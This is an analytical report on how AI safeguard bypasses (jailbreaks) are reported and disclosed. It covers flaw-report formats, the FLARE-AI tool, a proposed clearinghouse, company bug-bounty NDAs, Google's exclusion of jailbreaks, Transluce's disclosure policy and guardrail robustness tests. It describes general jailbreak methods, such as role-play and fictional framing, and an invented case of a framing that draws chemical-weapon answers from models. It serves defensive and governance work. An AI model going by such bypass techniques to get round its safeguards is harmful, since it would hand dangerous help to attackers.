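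The first proposal was a standard flaw report. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the finder states which system was tested and when, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags to help the recipient prioritise. For harmful answers, the report should also say how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. The developer can then distinguish a reliable technique from a prompt that worked by chance, without first repeating the whole study.

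The second proposal is for developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and published rules of engagement, which tell researchers what they may do while testing. A company would promise not to take legal action if it finds no evidence that a researcher broke these rules. People who find flaws could report them anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and repairs them. Many companies offer only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate for this.

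The third is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle developers' requests for more time. This addresses part of the problem of repair, because an outside body would decide when the embargo ends, and a developer could not extend it simply by saying that work continued.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) were more cautious in *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint blog post of 2 September 2025. They considered "safeguard bypass bounty programmes", which pay finders, and "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies thought such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage a culture of responsible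 disclosure. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, to deal with the weaknesses their own staff had found before inviting outsiders, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique ID.

Their reservations are mostly about whether developers could cope with the reports, which may take a great deal of work to sort and manage. A programme also does not by itself make a model safer. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, reports their warning that companies without mature security management might mishandle the bypasses people send them. The advice drew partly on AISI's own tests of safeguards and on its experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents, run by the company Gray Swan.

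The agencies endorsed programmes through which the public can report bypasses to developers, which is narrower than the "public disclosure" in Infosecurity Magazine's headline. They left open how public such programmes should be, how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. Their endorsement therefore does not extend to publishing every finding after an embargo.

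### One form for many recipients

Some of the researchers behind the 2025 proposal have since built part of the system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they had little in common. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs security research for the government. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. Most asked for the model's name but not its exact version or whether the finder had used the website, the API or another company's product, details that developers said they needed.

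The researchers also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. People who find flaws wanted a short reporting form, while those who receive the reports wanted a detailed one. The resulting open-source tool, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those that fit the case. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the tool does not accept the report and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities.

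In all other cases it produces a machine-readable report. The finder can download it and send it personally, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators that includes CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports sent to CERT/CC enter VINCE, the platform it already uses to coordinate the handling of software flaws. Experts there review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and advisories.

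FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, acknowledged that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also recognise that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, although the recipients will presumably keep the reports they receive.

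### The proposed clearinghouse

A form can send a report to several companies, but it does not grade the finding or make anyone respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their own programmes first, and an independent clearinghouse to take over much of the work later. They write from experience as finders. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, also tests models for developers and governments, so he has a professional interest in how such a system would treat testers.

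They ask developers for four things:

- NDAs that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Finders could also tell governments, and any other developer whose models have the same weakness.
- A published rubric for severity, detailed enough for a biologist or security specialist to apply. If the developer grades its own reports, an independent expert should hear appeals. Senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.
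- Reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, in place of contests that last a month or two and concern one product.
- Regular exchange of jailbreak data and defences between companies, with public information on how much they share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement for such exchanges among its members.

The clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them by one standard, coordinate repair and publication, and pay and credit the finders. The following case, including its numbers and embargo length, is invented to show how these functions work together. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for "reasonable time" and don't set a specific embargo length.

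A doctoral student finds that one way of framing a request gets two companies' models to answer questions about chemical weapons. She tried 40 requests, ten times each. Company A's model gave at least one apparently useful answer to 32 of them, and company B's did so for 27. The clearinghouse checks her identity and has her sign a limited NDA. Her report states the model versions, dates, settings and counts. She sends the prompts and answers separately, through a secure system that only a few specialists can access.

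The clearinghouse repeats the tests. Its chemists find that some of the answers are wrong in ways that make them useless, which reduces the counts to 26 and 20. The finding is still high-severity under the published rubric. On the same day, the clearinghouse notifies A and B, the relevant government agencies, and companies C and D, whose models the student never tried. C finds that its model has the same weakness, and D finds that its model does not. A 90-day embargo begins for all of them.

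Company A trains its classifier on examples of the attack and reports a fix after two weeks. To check that A has blocked more than one particular prompt, the clearinghouse tries reworded versions of the technique and gets useful answers to 2 of the 40 requests. It then shares A's training examples with B and C through a secure data set. C finishes on day 40. B asks for and gets another 30 days, and finishes on day 110. On day 120 the student publishes an account that names the general type of technique and the affected models, but gives no prompts or answers. She receives credit and a bounty from a fund the companies finance. The clearinghouse adds the three repair times of 14, 40 and 110 days to its public statistics.

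The decision to publish is hard if B has no fix on day 120. Publishing an unfixed flaw in ordinary software still helps users, who can switch off the product or take other precautions, but B's customers can do little to stop a stranger from asking B's model about chemical weapons. If the clearinghouse keeps waiting, B learns that it can put off publication by delaying a fix. The clearinghouse could instead announce that B's model remains vulnerable and withhold the technique. This would put pressure on B and give attackers less to work with, though it would still tell them which model to target. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect a clearinghouse to provide an institutional basis for mandatory deadlines, but do not say who would enforce them.

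### Whether the software model fits

Critics of coordinated disclosure for AI argue that it depends on a patching step that models lack. techUK (2025), a trade association for British technology companies, published a warning that businesses are wrong to expect the CVE process to work for AI threats as it does for "static lines of code". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google does not consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead.

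Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs must take so long, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but provide no acknowledgement and no place to describe the technique behind it. A separate legal form carries a notice that Google may take no action. Their criticism of the buttons is convincing even if repairs are slow, because a developer then has more reason to want detailed reports early. Slow repair does count against short, fixed embargoes, and against treating a CVE entry for a jailbreak as closed once the developer reports a fix.

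The proposals also depend on companies choosing to take part, and fear of lawsuits may discourage them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. The same fear gives a company a reason not to acknowledge an emailed bypass report. A clearinghouse would weaken that incentive because it would keep its own record of when it notified the company.

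## The case for confidential testing programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to look for ways past their safeguards against biological weapons, on condition that the testers keep their findings secret. The companies choose the testers and grade the results themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to narrow the NDAs used in these bounty programmes. There are good reasons to vet testers and to require secrecy until a flaw is fixed, but weaker reasons for the permanent silence that Anthropic can impose.

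### Why keep a bypass secret

A universal jailbreak in biology is dangerous as soon as someone malicious has it, because anyone with an ordinary account can paste in the prompt and ask their own questions. On Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. By that reasoning, keeping a bypass confidential makes it less dangerous even before anyone fixes it.

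Because repairs are often incomplete, there is also some reason to keep the exact prompt secret afterwards.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, is a prominent critic of NDAs but accepts the need for secrecy until a flaw is fixed. She co-wrote the international standard on disclosing software flaws. Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* reports that one of the standard's principles is to let as few people as possible know about a flaw until the company has fixed it.

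Vetting protects what a programme gives its testers. Anthropic, for example, sends them its list of harmful biology questions and gives them free access to a version of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. Malicious applicants are a realistic worry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. But vetting can't stop such people from attacking the commercial product through an ordinary account.

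The companies also want to give finders a reason to come to them. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) describes bounties as an incentive to report flaws instead of exploiting them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. Vetting weakens this argument, because the finders most tempted to sell are probably among the least likely to be admitted, and a bounty programme they can't enter gives them no reason not to sell.

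### Who gets in and what they can win

Anthropic began with an invitation-only trial on the bounty platform HackerOne in August 2024. Axios reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers that the company had not yet released. Anthropic limited the number of participants so that it could respond to submissions quickly. Its current programme has no closing date, and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets the maximum reward at $35,000.

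OpenAI started with short contests. It opened one in July 2025 with ten questions on biology and chemistry (OpenAI, 2025) and another in August for GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025). The first person to get all ten answers with a single prompt would win $25,000, and the first team to do so with several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions, all on biology, and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. It covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application.

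In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would turn this contest into an ongoing private programme, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, for GPT-5.6 and later models. It also doubled the reward to $50,000, including for GPT-5.5, which testers could attack until 27 July.

The table compares these programmes with the one Anthropic opened for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The terms of Anthropic's programme come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

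| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology | OpenAI, ongoing biology | Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Invited testers and accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| What counts as success | A new universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers to Anthropic's questions | One prompt that gets all five answers in a new chat without triggering moderation | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biology challenge | A cyber jailbreak, which Anthropic reviews |
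| Highest payment | $35,000 | $25,000, later $50,000 | $50,000 | None |
| What testers must keep secret | Jailbreaks, questions, details of models and safeguards, names of other testers | All prompts, answers, findings and messages | Whatever the NDA covers; the announcement does not list it | The finding, until they agree a date with Anthropic |
| After a fix | Still secret unless Anthropic consents | No end to the secrecy stated | No end to the secrecy stated | Testers may publish on the agreed date |

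OpenAI offered the full GPT-5.5 reward only for a prompt that obtained all five answers. A prompt that obtained four would exceed the 75% threshold at which FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal, but would earn only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. The current bounties at both companies cover only biology, although they are usually labelled CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A bypass that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, like the one Barton-Cooper emailed to SpaceXAI, would not qualify.

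People outside the bounty programmes have few places to report a bypass. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that these people have nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely and directly to developers. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal biological jailbreaks. Anthropic also provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks, which it excludes from its public bounty for ordinary security flaws. It offers no bounty through either route. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, and invites researchers to apply to its private ones.

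### Silence after the repair

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, with no time limit. If the company announces that it blocked an attack, the person who found the attack therefore cannot publicly correct its account without its consent.

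Moussouris, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, asked why researchers would accept an NDA just to tell a company about its own faults, with no guarantee of payment. Her criticism comes from experience with software bounties. She told Computer Weekly that some companies use NDAs to hide flaws they never repair, and that her own firm, which manages bounty programmes, often finds "a big pile of unfixed bugs". Schneier, in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, points to an investigation in which she and other experts called this use of bounties a "perversion".

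Moussouris also warns that NDAs can encourage publication. If a company pays the first person who finds a flaw to report it and keep it secret, anyone who finds it later gets nothing for reporting it and has a reason to go public. OpenAI offered its main GPT-5.5 prize only to the first person to succeed. Later finders in the contest had also signed the NDA, so the risk comes from people outside the contest, who had no prize to lose by publishing.

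Anthropic says its NDA is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality. A better argument is that flaws are hard to repair completely, but that only justifies withholding the prompt and the harmful answers. It doesn't justify hiding, after a repair, that a tester found a universal jailbreak, which model it affected and how long the company took to respond. Those facts would be little use to an attacker but would help customers and governments judge the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public, and their criticism is justified for this kind of information.

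Anthropic's cyber programme shows that the company can accept bypass reports without requiring reporters to stay silent permanently. Anthropic announced the programme on 30 June 2026, as the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

There is a case for stricter rules in biology. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in someone's software, the owner can often patch it, but people have no comparably quick protection against a new pathogen. This justifies a longer embargo and less technical detail on publication, but not a permanent embargo.

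The difference in payment is harder to explain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals already use jailbreaks, so there are plausible buyers for a cyber bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic's black-market argument would therefore support paying for cyber reports too.

### Telling a second developer

A tester who has signed an NDA may discover that the same jailbreak works on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it legally ambiguous whether the tester can report it to that company. Anthropic's public terms look stricter, since they forbid disclosing any jailbreak "outside of the Program" without consent, which would seem to include telling OpenAI. But for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) to report a flaw separately to every AI company affected, and promises never to restrict such reports.

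Developers have a way to share bypasses with one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) records that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. The flaws include jailbreaks. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, lists six members in testimony for a June 2026 hearing: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's bounty terms allow it to share what testers submit, so a finding could reach the other five without the tester breaking the NDA.

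The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on the first year of the Forum's information-sharing agreement. Members had shared whole collections of jailbreaks as well as improved safety protocols, and the Forum had used the agreement to develop evaluation data and guidance on prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The update gives no figures for how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them or how many repairs followed.

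The tester therefore cannot know whether a second company has received a particular finding. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, so it would not receive the finding under the agreement as signed, although the Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an exception to NDAs for such cases, which would close this gap without making the jailbreak public.

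### Grading without appeal

The NDAs make the companies' control over grading matter more. If OpenAI wrongly rejects a jailbreak, someone who has signed the NDA gets no reward and must keep quiet, whereas someone outside the programme can show the evidence to others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, raised this objection to the GPT-5.5 bounty. They quote one user with an interest in the field who called signing an NDA "a lot to ask".

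Anthropic uses an internal rubric to measure how detailed and accurate the answers are, and pays on a sliding scale. Testers receive the questions but don't see the rubric, and the company makes the final decision at its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's five questions give testers a clearer target, but OpenAI still decides whether each answer is good enough.

A company that judges reports of flaws in its own safeguards has a reason to be strict, since each universal jailbreak it accepts costs it money and embarrasses it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this concern about OpenAI's public safety bounty. OpenAI doesn't show which reports it accepts or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it judges them fairly.

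Keeping the rubric secret is easier to defend than offering no appeal. A specialist grading an answer about a pathogen has to know what a correct one contains, and a detailed public rubric could reveal some of that. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals, and that expert could sign the same NDA and check disputed results without revealing anything. Neither company's published terms provide for such a review. Their programme pages also do not give the number of testers, submissions or rewards, so readers cannot tell whether few jailbreaks succeed or graders accept few of them.

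### Tests by governments

Government testers can examine safeguards in secret and have no competing product to sell, so they could serve as an independent check. In the United States, this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, the CAISI researchers who tried Fable 5's old and new safeguards agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company's account is good evidence that a government team examined the safeguards, but it omits how many attacks the researchers tried and how many succeeded, so the result can't be compared with SecureBio's refusal rates or FAR.AI's ranking.

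Anthropic has promised selected government partners more access. When a model significantly advances capabilities that matter for national security, they will be able to test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. The company has also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that they can test those independently. It has not said that the results will be public, and it will presumably be the one to decide initially which jailbreaks are significant enough to report.

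The UK AI Security Institute also tests safeguards. Some governments use outside testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that FAR.AI tests released models for clients including the EU AI Office. Developers may also brief officials informally. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes voluntary briefings that can include preliminary results from a company's attacks on its own models. The company and the agency agree on what is useful to share, so the briefings are a weak check on a company that would prefer to say little.

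Sharing flaws more widely with governments increases the risk of a leak. Moussouris objects to laws that require software companies to report flaws to governments before repairing them, because hostile states will look for the "leakiest party" among those notified. Reporting jailbreaks carries the same risk, particularly when several agencies receive the full prompt. A company can reduce this risk by telling most agencies only which model is affected and how serious the bypass is, and giving the prompt to the one team that will test the repair.

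## The case that most bypasses are not security vulnerabilities

In both coordinated disclosure and confidential bounties, an outsider reports a bypass and the developer fixes it, much as with a software flaw. But Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google's stated reasons are convincing for most jailbreaks but weak for the most dangerous ones.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

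A typical software flaw has an exact boundary, and fixing the code removes it for everyone. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contrast such flaws with "abuse risks", which are often inherent in a useful feature. Google usually keeps the feature and tries to stop people from exploiting it at scale. Many jailbreaks fit this description. A model that writes crime fiction will describe crimes, and its developer can't remove that ability without making the fiction worse.

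Confirming that a jailbreak works can also be hard. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes reports that the company's bounty team could not reproduce even with a clear screen recording. Closely related models respond differently, and further training can make a problem disappear and later return. When an attempt to reproduce a report fails, the staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, even 50 tries would probably miss it.

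Finally, many jailbreaks give an attacker nothing new. When Google (2023) extended its bounties to generative AI, it excluded harmful uses that other tools already allowed, including getting answers to harmful questions when those answers were already online. Much of the research on jailbreaks would fall under this exclusion. For example, people can answer the requests in Souly and colleagues' set with an internet search. A jailbreak that obtained answers to all of them would show that the guardrail was weak, but would save an attacker little more than time.

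### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude

Google's bounty team gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who types it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same.
- Any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and blocking them all may be infeasible.

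The team acknowledged that jailbreaks had "real, negative effects" and said that researchers kept asking for their inclusion. It planned grants for selected researchers to study how to classify and deduplicate jailbreaks. It still considered some AI flaws suitable for a bounty. In its first year, it received more than 140 reports on generative AI products, and about one in six led to a mitigation, about the same rate as for Google's other products.

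Google kept the exclusion when it opened a separate AI bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are out of scope, although Google still wants to hear about them. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct people to each product's feedback function because it records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

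Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly excluded jailbreaks and problems with a model's content from their disclosure programmes. These programmes cover conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI's bounty rules list model issues as "out of scope" and direct such reports to an email address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

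### How far Google's reasons go

The argument that a bypass affects only the user's own session is convincing when someone makes a chatbot swear, but it fails when the answer helps that user attack somebody else. An assessment limited to the effect on Google's users will miss the harm to victims of a chemical weapon, for example.

Automated tools make the problem of duplicate reports worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each of two models in FAR.AI's ranking. A bounty programme would have to decide whether to pay for one finding or for hundreds. Google is already struggling with reports of ordinary bugs. According to its *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source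 bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme on 1 October 2026 because most of a surge of automated submissions were invalid.

But duplicates are mainly a problem for programmes that pay. Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme for Fable 5 doesn't have to decide who reported a jailbreak first. Google could also run an unpaid programme and still keep jailbreaks out of its bounty. It would need staff to sort the reports, and could limit the work by accepting only universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous fields.

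Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If they are right, the plausible claim that jailbreaks are infinite matters less, because a developer can usefully act on one report without first finding every other jailbreak.

The feedback buttons suit complaints about a single answer, not reports of a technique, and they aren't available through an API. Google is right about metadata, but a form can ask for the same details, and FLARE-AI's form already asks for some of them.

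Excluding jailbreaks from a programme also affects what finders may safely do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security research may not clearly apply to jailbreaks when a programme excludes them. But Google's bounty team says "we buy bugs, not silence" and asks only for reasonable notice before publication. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak in a Google model is therefore not bound by the kind of permanent NDA that Anthropic imposes in biology, but has nobody at Google to agree a publication date with.

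### What one more jailbreak teaches

Some researchers are also tired of jailbreaks. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, Rando likens the field to the competition for small gains in score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. He considers refusal a security feature, and credits the first jailbreak studies with exposing a vulnerability in it by showing that changes to the input can defeat it. But he objects that most later papers exploit the same vulnerability, for instance by moving the harmful request into another fictional scenario and reporting a success rate five per cent higher.

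He compares this with research on buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. After a famous paper explained the attack, the influential work found fundamentally different ways to exploit such flaws or built defences against them. Researchers did not write hundreds more papers with further examples.

Rando would accept a paper on a new jailbreak if it broke a defence claimed to be robust, such as Circuit Breakers, which interferes with a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce harmful content. He would also accept one that revealed a new kind of weakness, for example by altering a model's internal activations directly, or that examined a new kind of system, such as an agent or a model that takes images as well as text. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch would not qualify, because researchers already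 know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

A study can also use old attacks to answer a new question, as Nikolić and colleagues did when they measured whether jailbroken models still gave correct answers. Rando himself describes jailbreaks as evaluation tools, and notes that researchers still test defences with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than its slightly improved successors.

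Colleagues told Rando that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, and that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge. He largely agrees, but thinks the same people would achieve more on other problems. Others argued that commercial systems are getting harder to break. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the progress to closed products with many components, which are also harder for outsiders to study.

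Rando's distinction between a vulnerability and the many attacks that exploit it suggests that Google could handle duplicate reports by treating all role-play jailbreaks as one known issue and paying only for new kinds. This would work for a bounty, but it would be a bad way to decide which reports to read. A developer needs to know the same day if an old role-play trick gets a new model to help with a biological weapon, even though researchers would learn almost nothing from it.

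### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats a few bypasses as security vulnerabilities and most as something else. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that passes three tests:

- **Agreement:** it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
- **Uplift:** malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them a meaningful gain in capability.
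- **Fix:** a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before making them public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of that notice, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

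Everything else is a behavioural flaw, which includes most problems with safeguards as well as flattery, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to publish and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Publishing at once makes sense when the news would help customers choose a safer product without meaningfully helping attackers.

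Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities because they work so broadly that people could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A narrower bypass can also qualify if it directly concerns one of those fields. The fix test is harder to satisfy. If a fix means that no similar jailbreak will ever work, Google's doubts apply and hardly any jailbreak would pass. The classification makes sense only if blocking the reported technique and its close variants counts as a fix.

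Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI. Transluce says requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in independent evaluations. That description includes no deadline or definition of a vulnerability, so the 60 days and the three tests appear to be Transluce's own choices. Another evaluator could presumably comply with a different policy.

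The standard has some support beyond Transluce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the forum's founding members, and reports that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. SecureBio bases its principles on the standard. However, compliance with the standard is not an independent endorsement of Transluce's policy because, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Conrad Stosz is both Transluce's head of governance and the forum's chair.

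### The tests applied to two invented findings

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to speak as a Victorian burglar, and in 18 out of 20 attempts it explains how to pick a cheap padlock. Another tester finds a way of phrasing requests that gets a commercial model to answer 41 out of 50 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. Biologists check the answers and conclude that they would help even someone who already had access to the internet.

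| | Padlock | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Doubtful; many people would see no harm in the answer | Yes |
| Uplift | None; books and videos explain the same thing | Yes, according to the biologists |
| Fix | The developer can block the burglar, but a locksmith or a novelist may work as well | The developer can train its classifier on the technique |
| Category | Behavioural flaw | Security vulnerability |

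The padlock finding is reproducible, but that isn't enough to make it a vulnerability. The tester could publish it the same day, prompt included, and warning the developer first would achieve little. Reporting it would only add to a bounty team's backlog, and Google's exclusion handles this kind of case well.

With the pathogen finding, Transluce would notify the developer and could also warn other companies. It might withhold some working prompts from the developer, as its policy allows, and use them later to check that the fix covers more than the ones it shared. By day 60 it would generally announce that the jailbreak existed. It could still withhold the harmful answers and the details of the technique under an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good.

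The outcome is less clear if the pathogen model is open-weight, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't repair copies that people already have, so the finding may fail the fix test. It would then count as a behavioural flaw, like flattery, even though open weights make it more dangerous. The three tests would not protect the public in this case, but Transluce's exception for harmful information specifically mentions open-weight models, so the details could stay private.

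Other exceptions could weaken the policy. Transluce may sign an NDA to get privileged access to a system, in which case it promises only to follow the spirit of the policy within the NDA's terms. It may also give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its programme might therefore get no advance warning of the pathogen finding. That would give companies a reason to set up a channel for reporting jailbreaks, but if one refused, its model would stay vulnerable for longer and the public would bear the risk.

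## What a bypass result shows about a guardrail

A bypass proves that a guardrail can fail, but not that a competitor that passed the same test is safer. Whether the test supports that comparison depends on which attacks the testers tried, how long they persisted and what they counted. Tests published between November 2025 and December 2026 range from a fixed list of 1,445 prompts to four covert attempts by government investigators, and they support quite different conclusions.

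### Known prompts and unseen prompts

The simplest test sends a fixed list of prompts to a guardrail and counts its mistakes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran this test on ten safety classifiers that anyone can download, most of them from large companies such as Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. About a third of the 1,445 prompts were harmless, so an accurate classifier had to allow those and block the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, at 85.3%.

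Most of the prompts came from published collections, which the classifiers' makers could have used in training. Young also wrote 145 new prompts, 135 of which a classifier should block. About half of the 145 were framed as ordinary business or research, and the rest ranged from blunt harmful requests to borderline cases. Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of the published prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. All nine classifiers for which Young gives both figures did worse on the new prompts.

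One possible explanation is contamination, meaning the test prompts or close copies of them were in the training data. A contaminated classifier can recognise the test prompts without being good at recognising harm. Young considers contamination possible but says the results can't prove it, because the new prompts also differed in style. In one new prompt, the writer poses as a supplier and asks how to get access to a customer's database. A real supplier might ask the same question, so a classifier that allows it has not clearly made a mistake.

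Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing many more new prompts in the blunt style of the public collections. If Qwen3Guard failed on those too, contamination would be the likely cause. If it blocked them, the cause would be the less direct wording of the other new prompts.

The size of the drop can also mislead, because the public set contained about 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten. Based on estimates from Young's totals, Qwen3Guard blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the new harmful ones, so its drop is real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked an estimated fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in each set. Its reported drop of 26 percentage points comes almost entirely from the harmless public prompts, nearly all of which it correctly allowed.

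Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts, and singles out IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But a classifier that does poorly on both familiar and new prompts will also show a small drop. Granite classified 49.7% of the new prompts correctly, more than Qwen3Guard did, but it allowed only 65.7% of the harmless prompts overall. A buyer would learn more from separate figures for the share of unseen harmful prompts a guardrail blocks and the share of harmless prompts it allows.

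### Attacks that respond to the defence

A fixed list of prompts, even entirely new ones, does not represent an attacker who learns from each refusal. Young cites earlier research in which simple adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against leading models trained to refuse. A low success rate on a fixed list is therefore best read as a minimum, since an attacker who adapts will usually do better.

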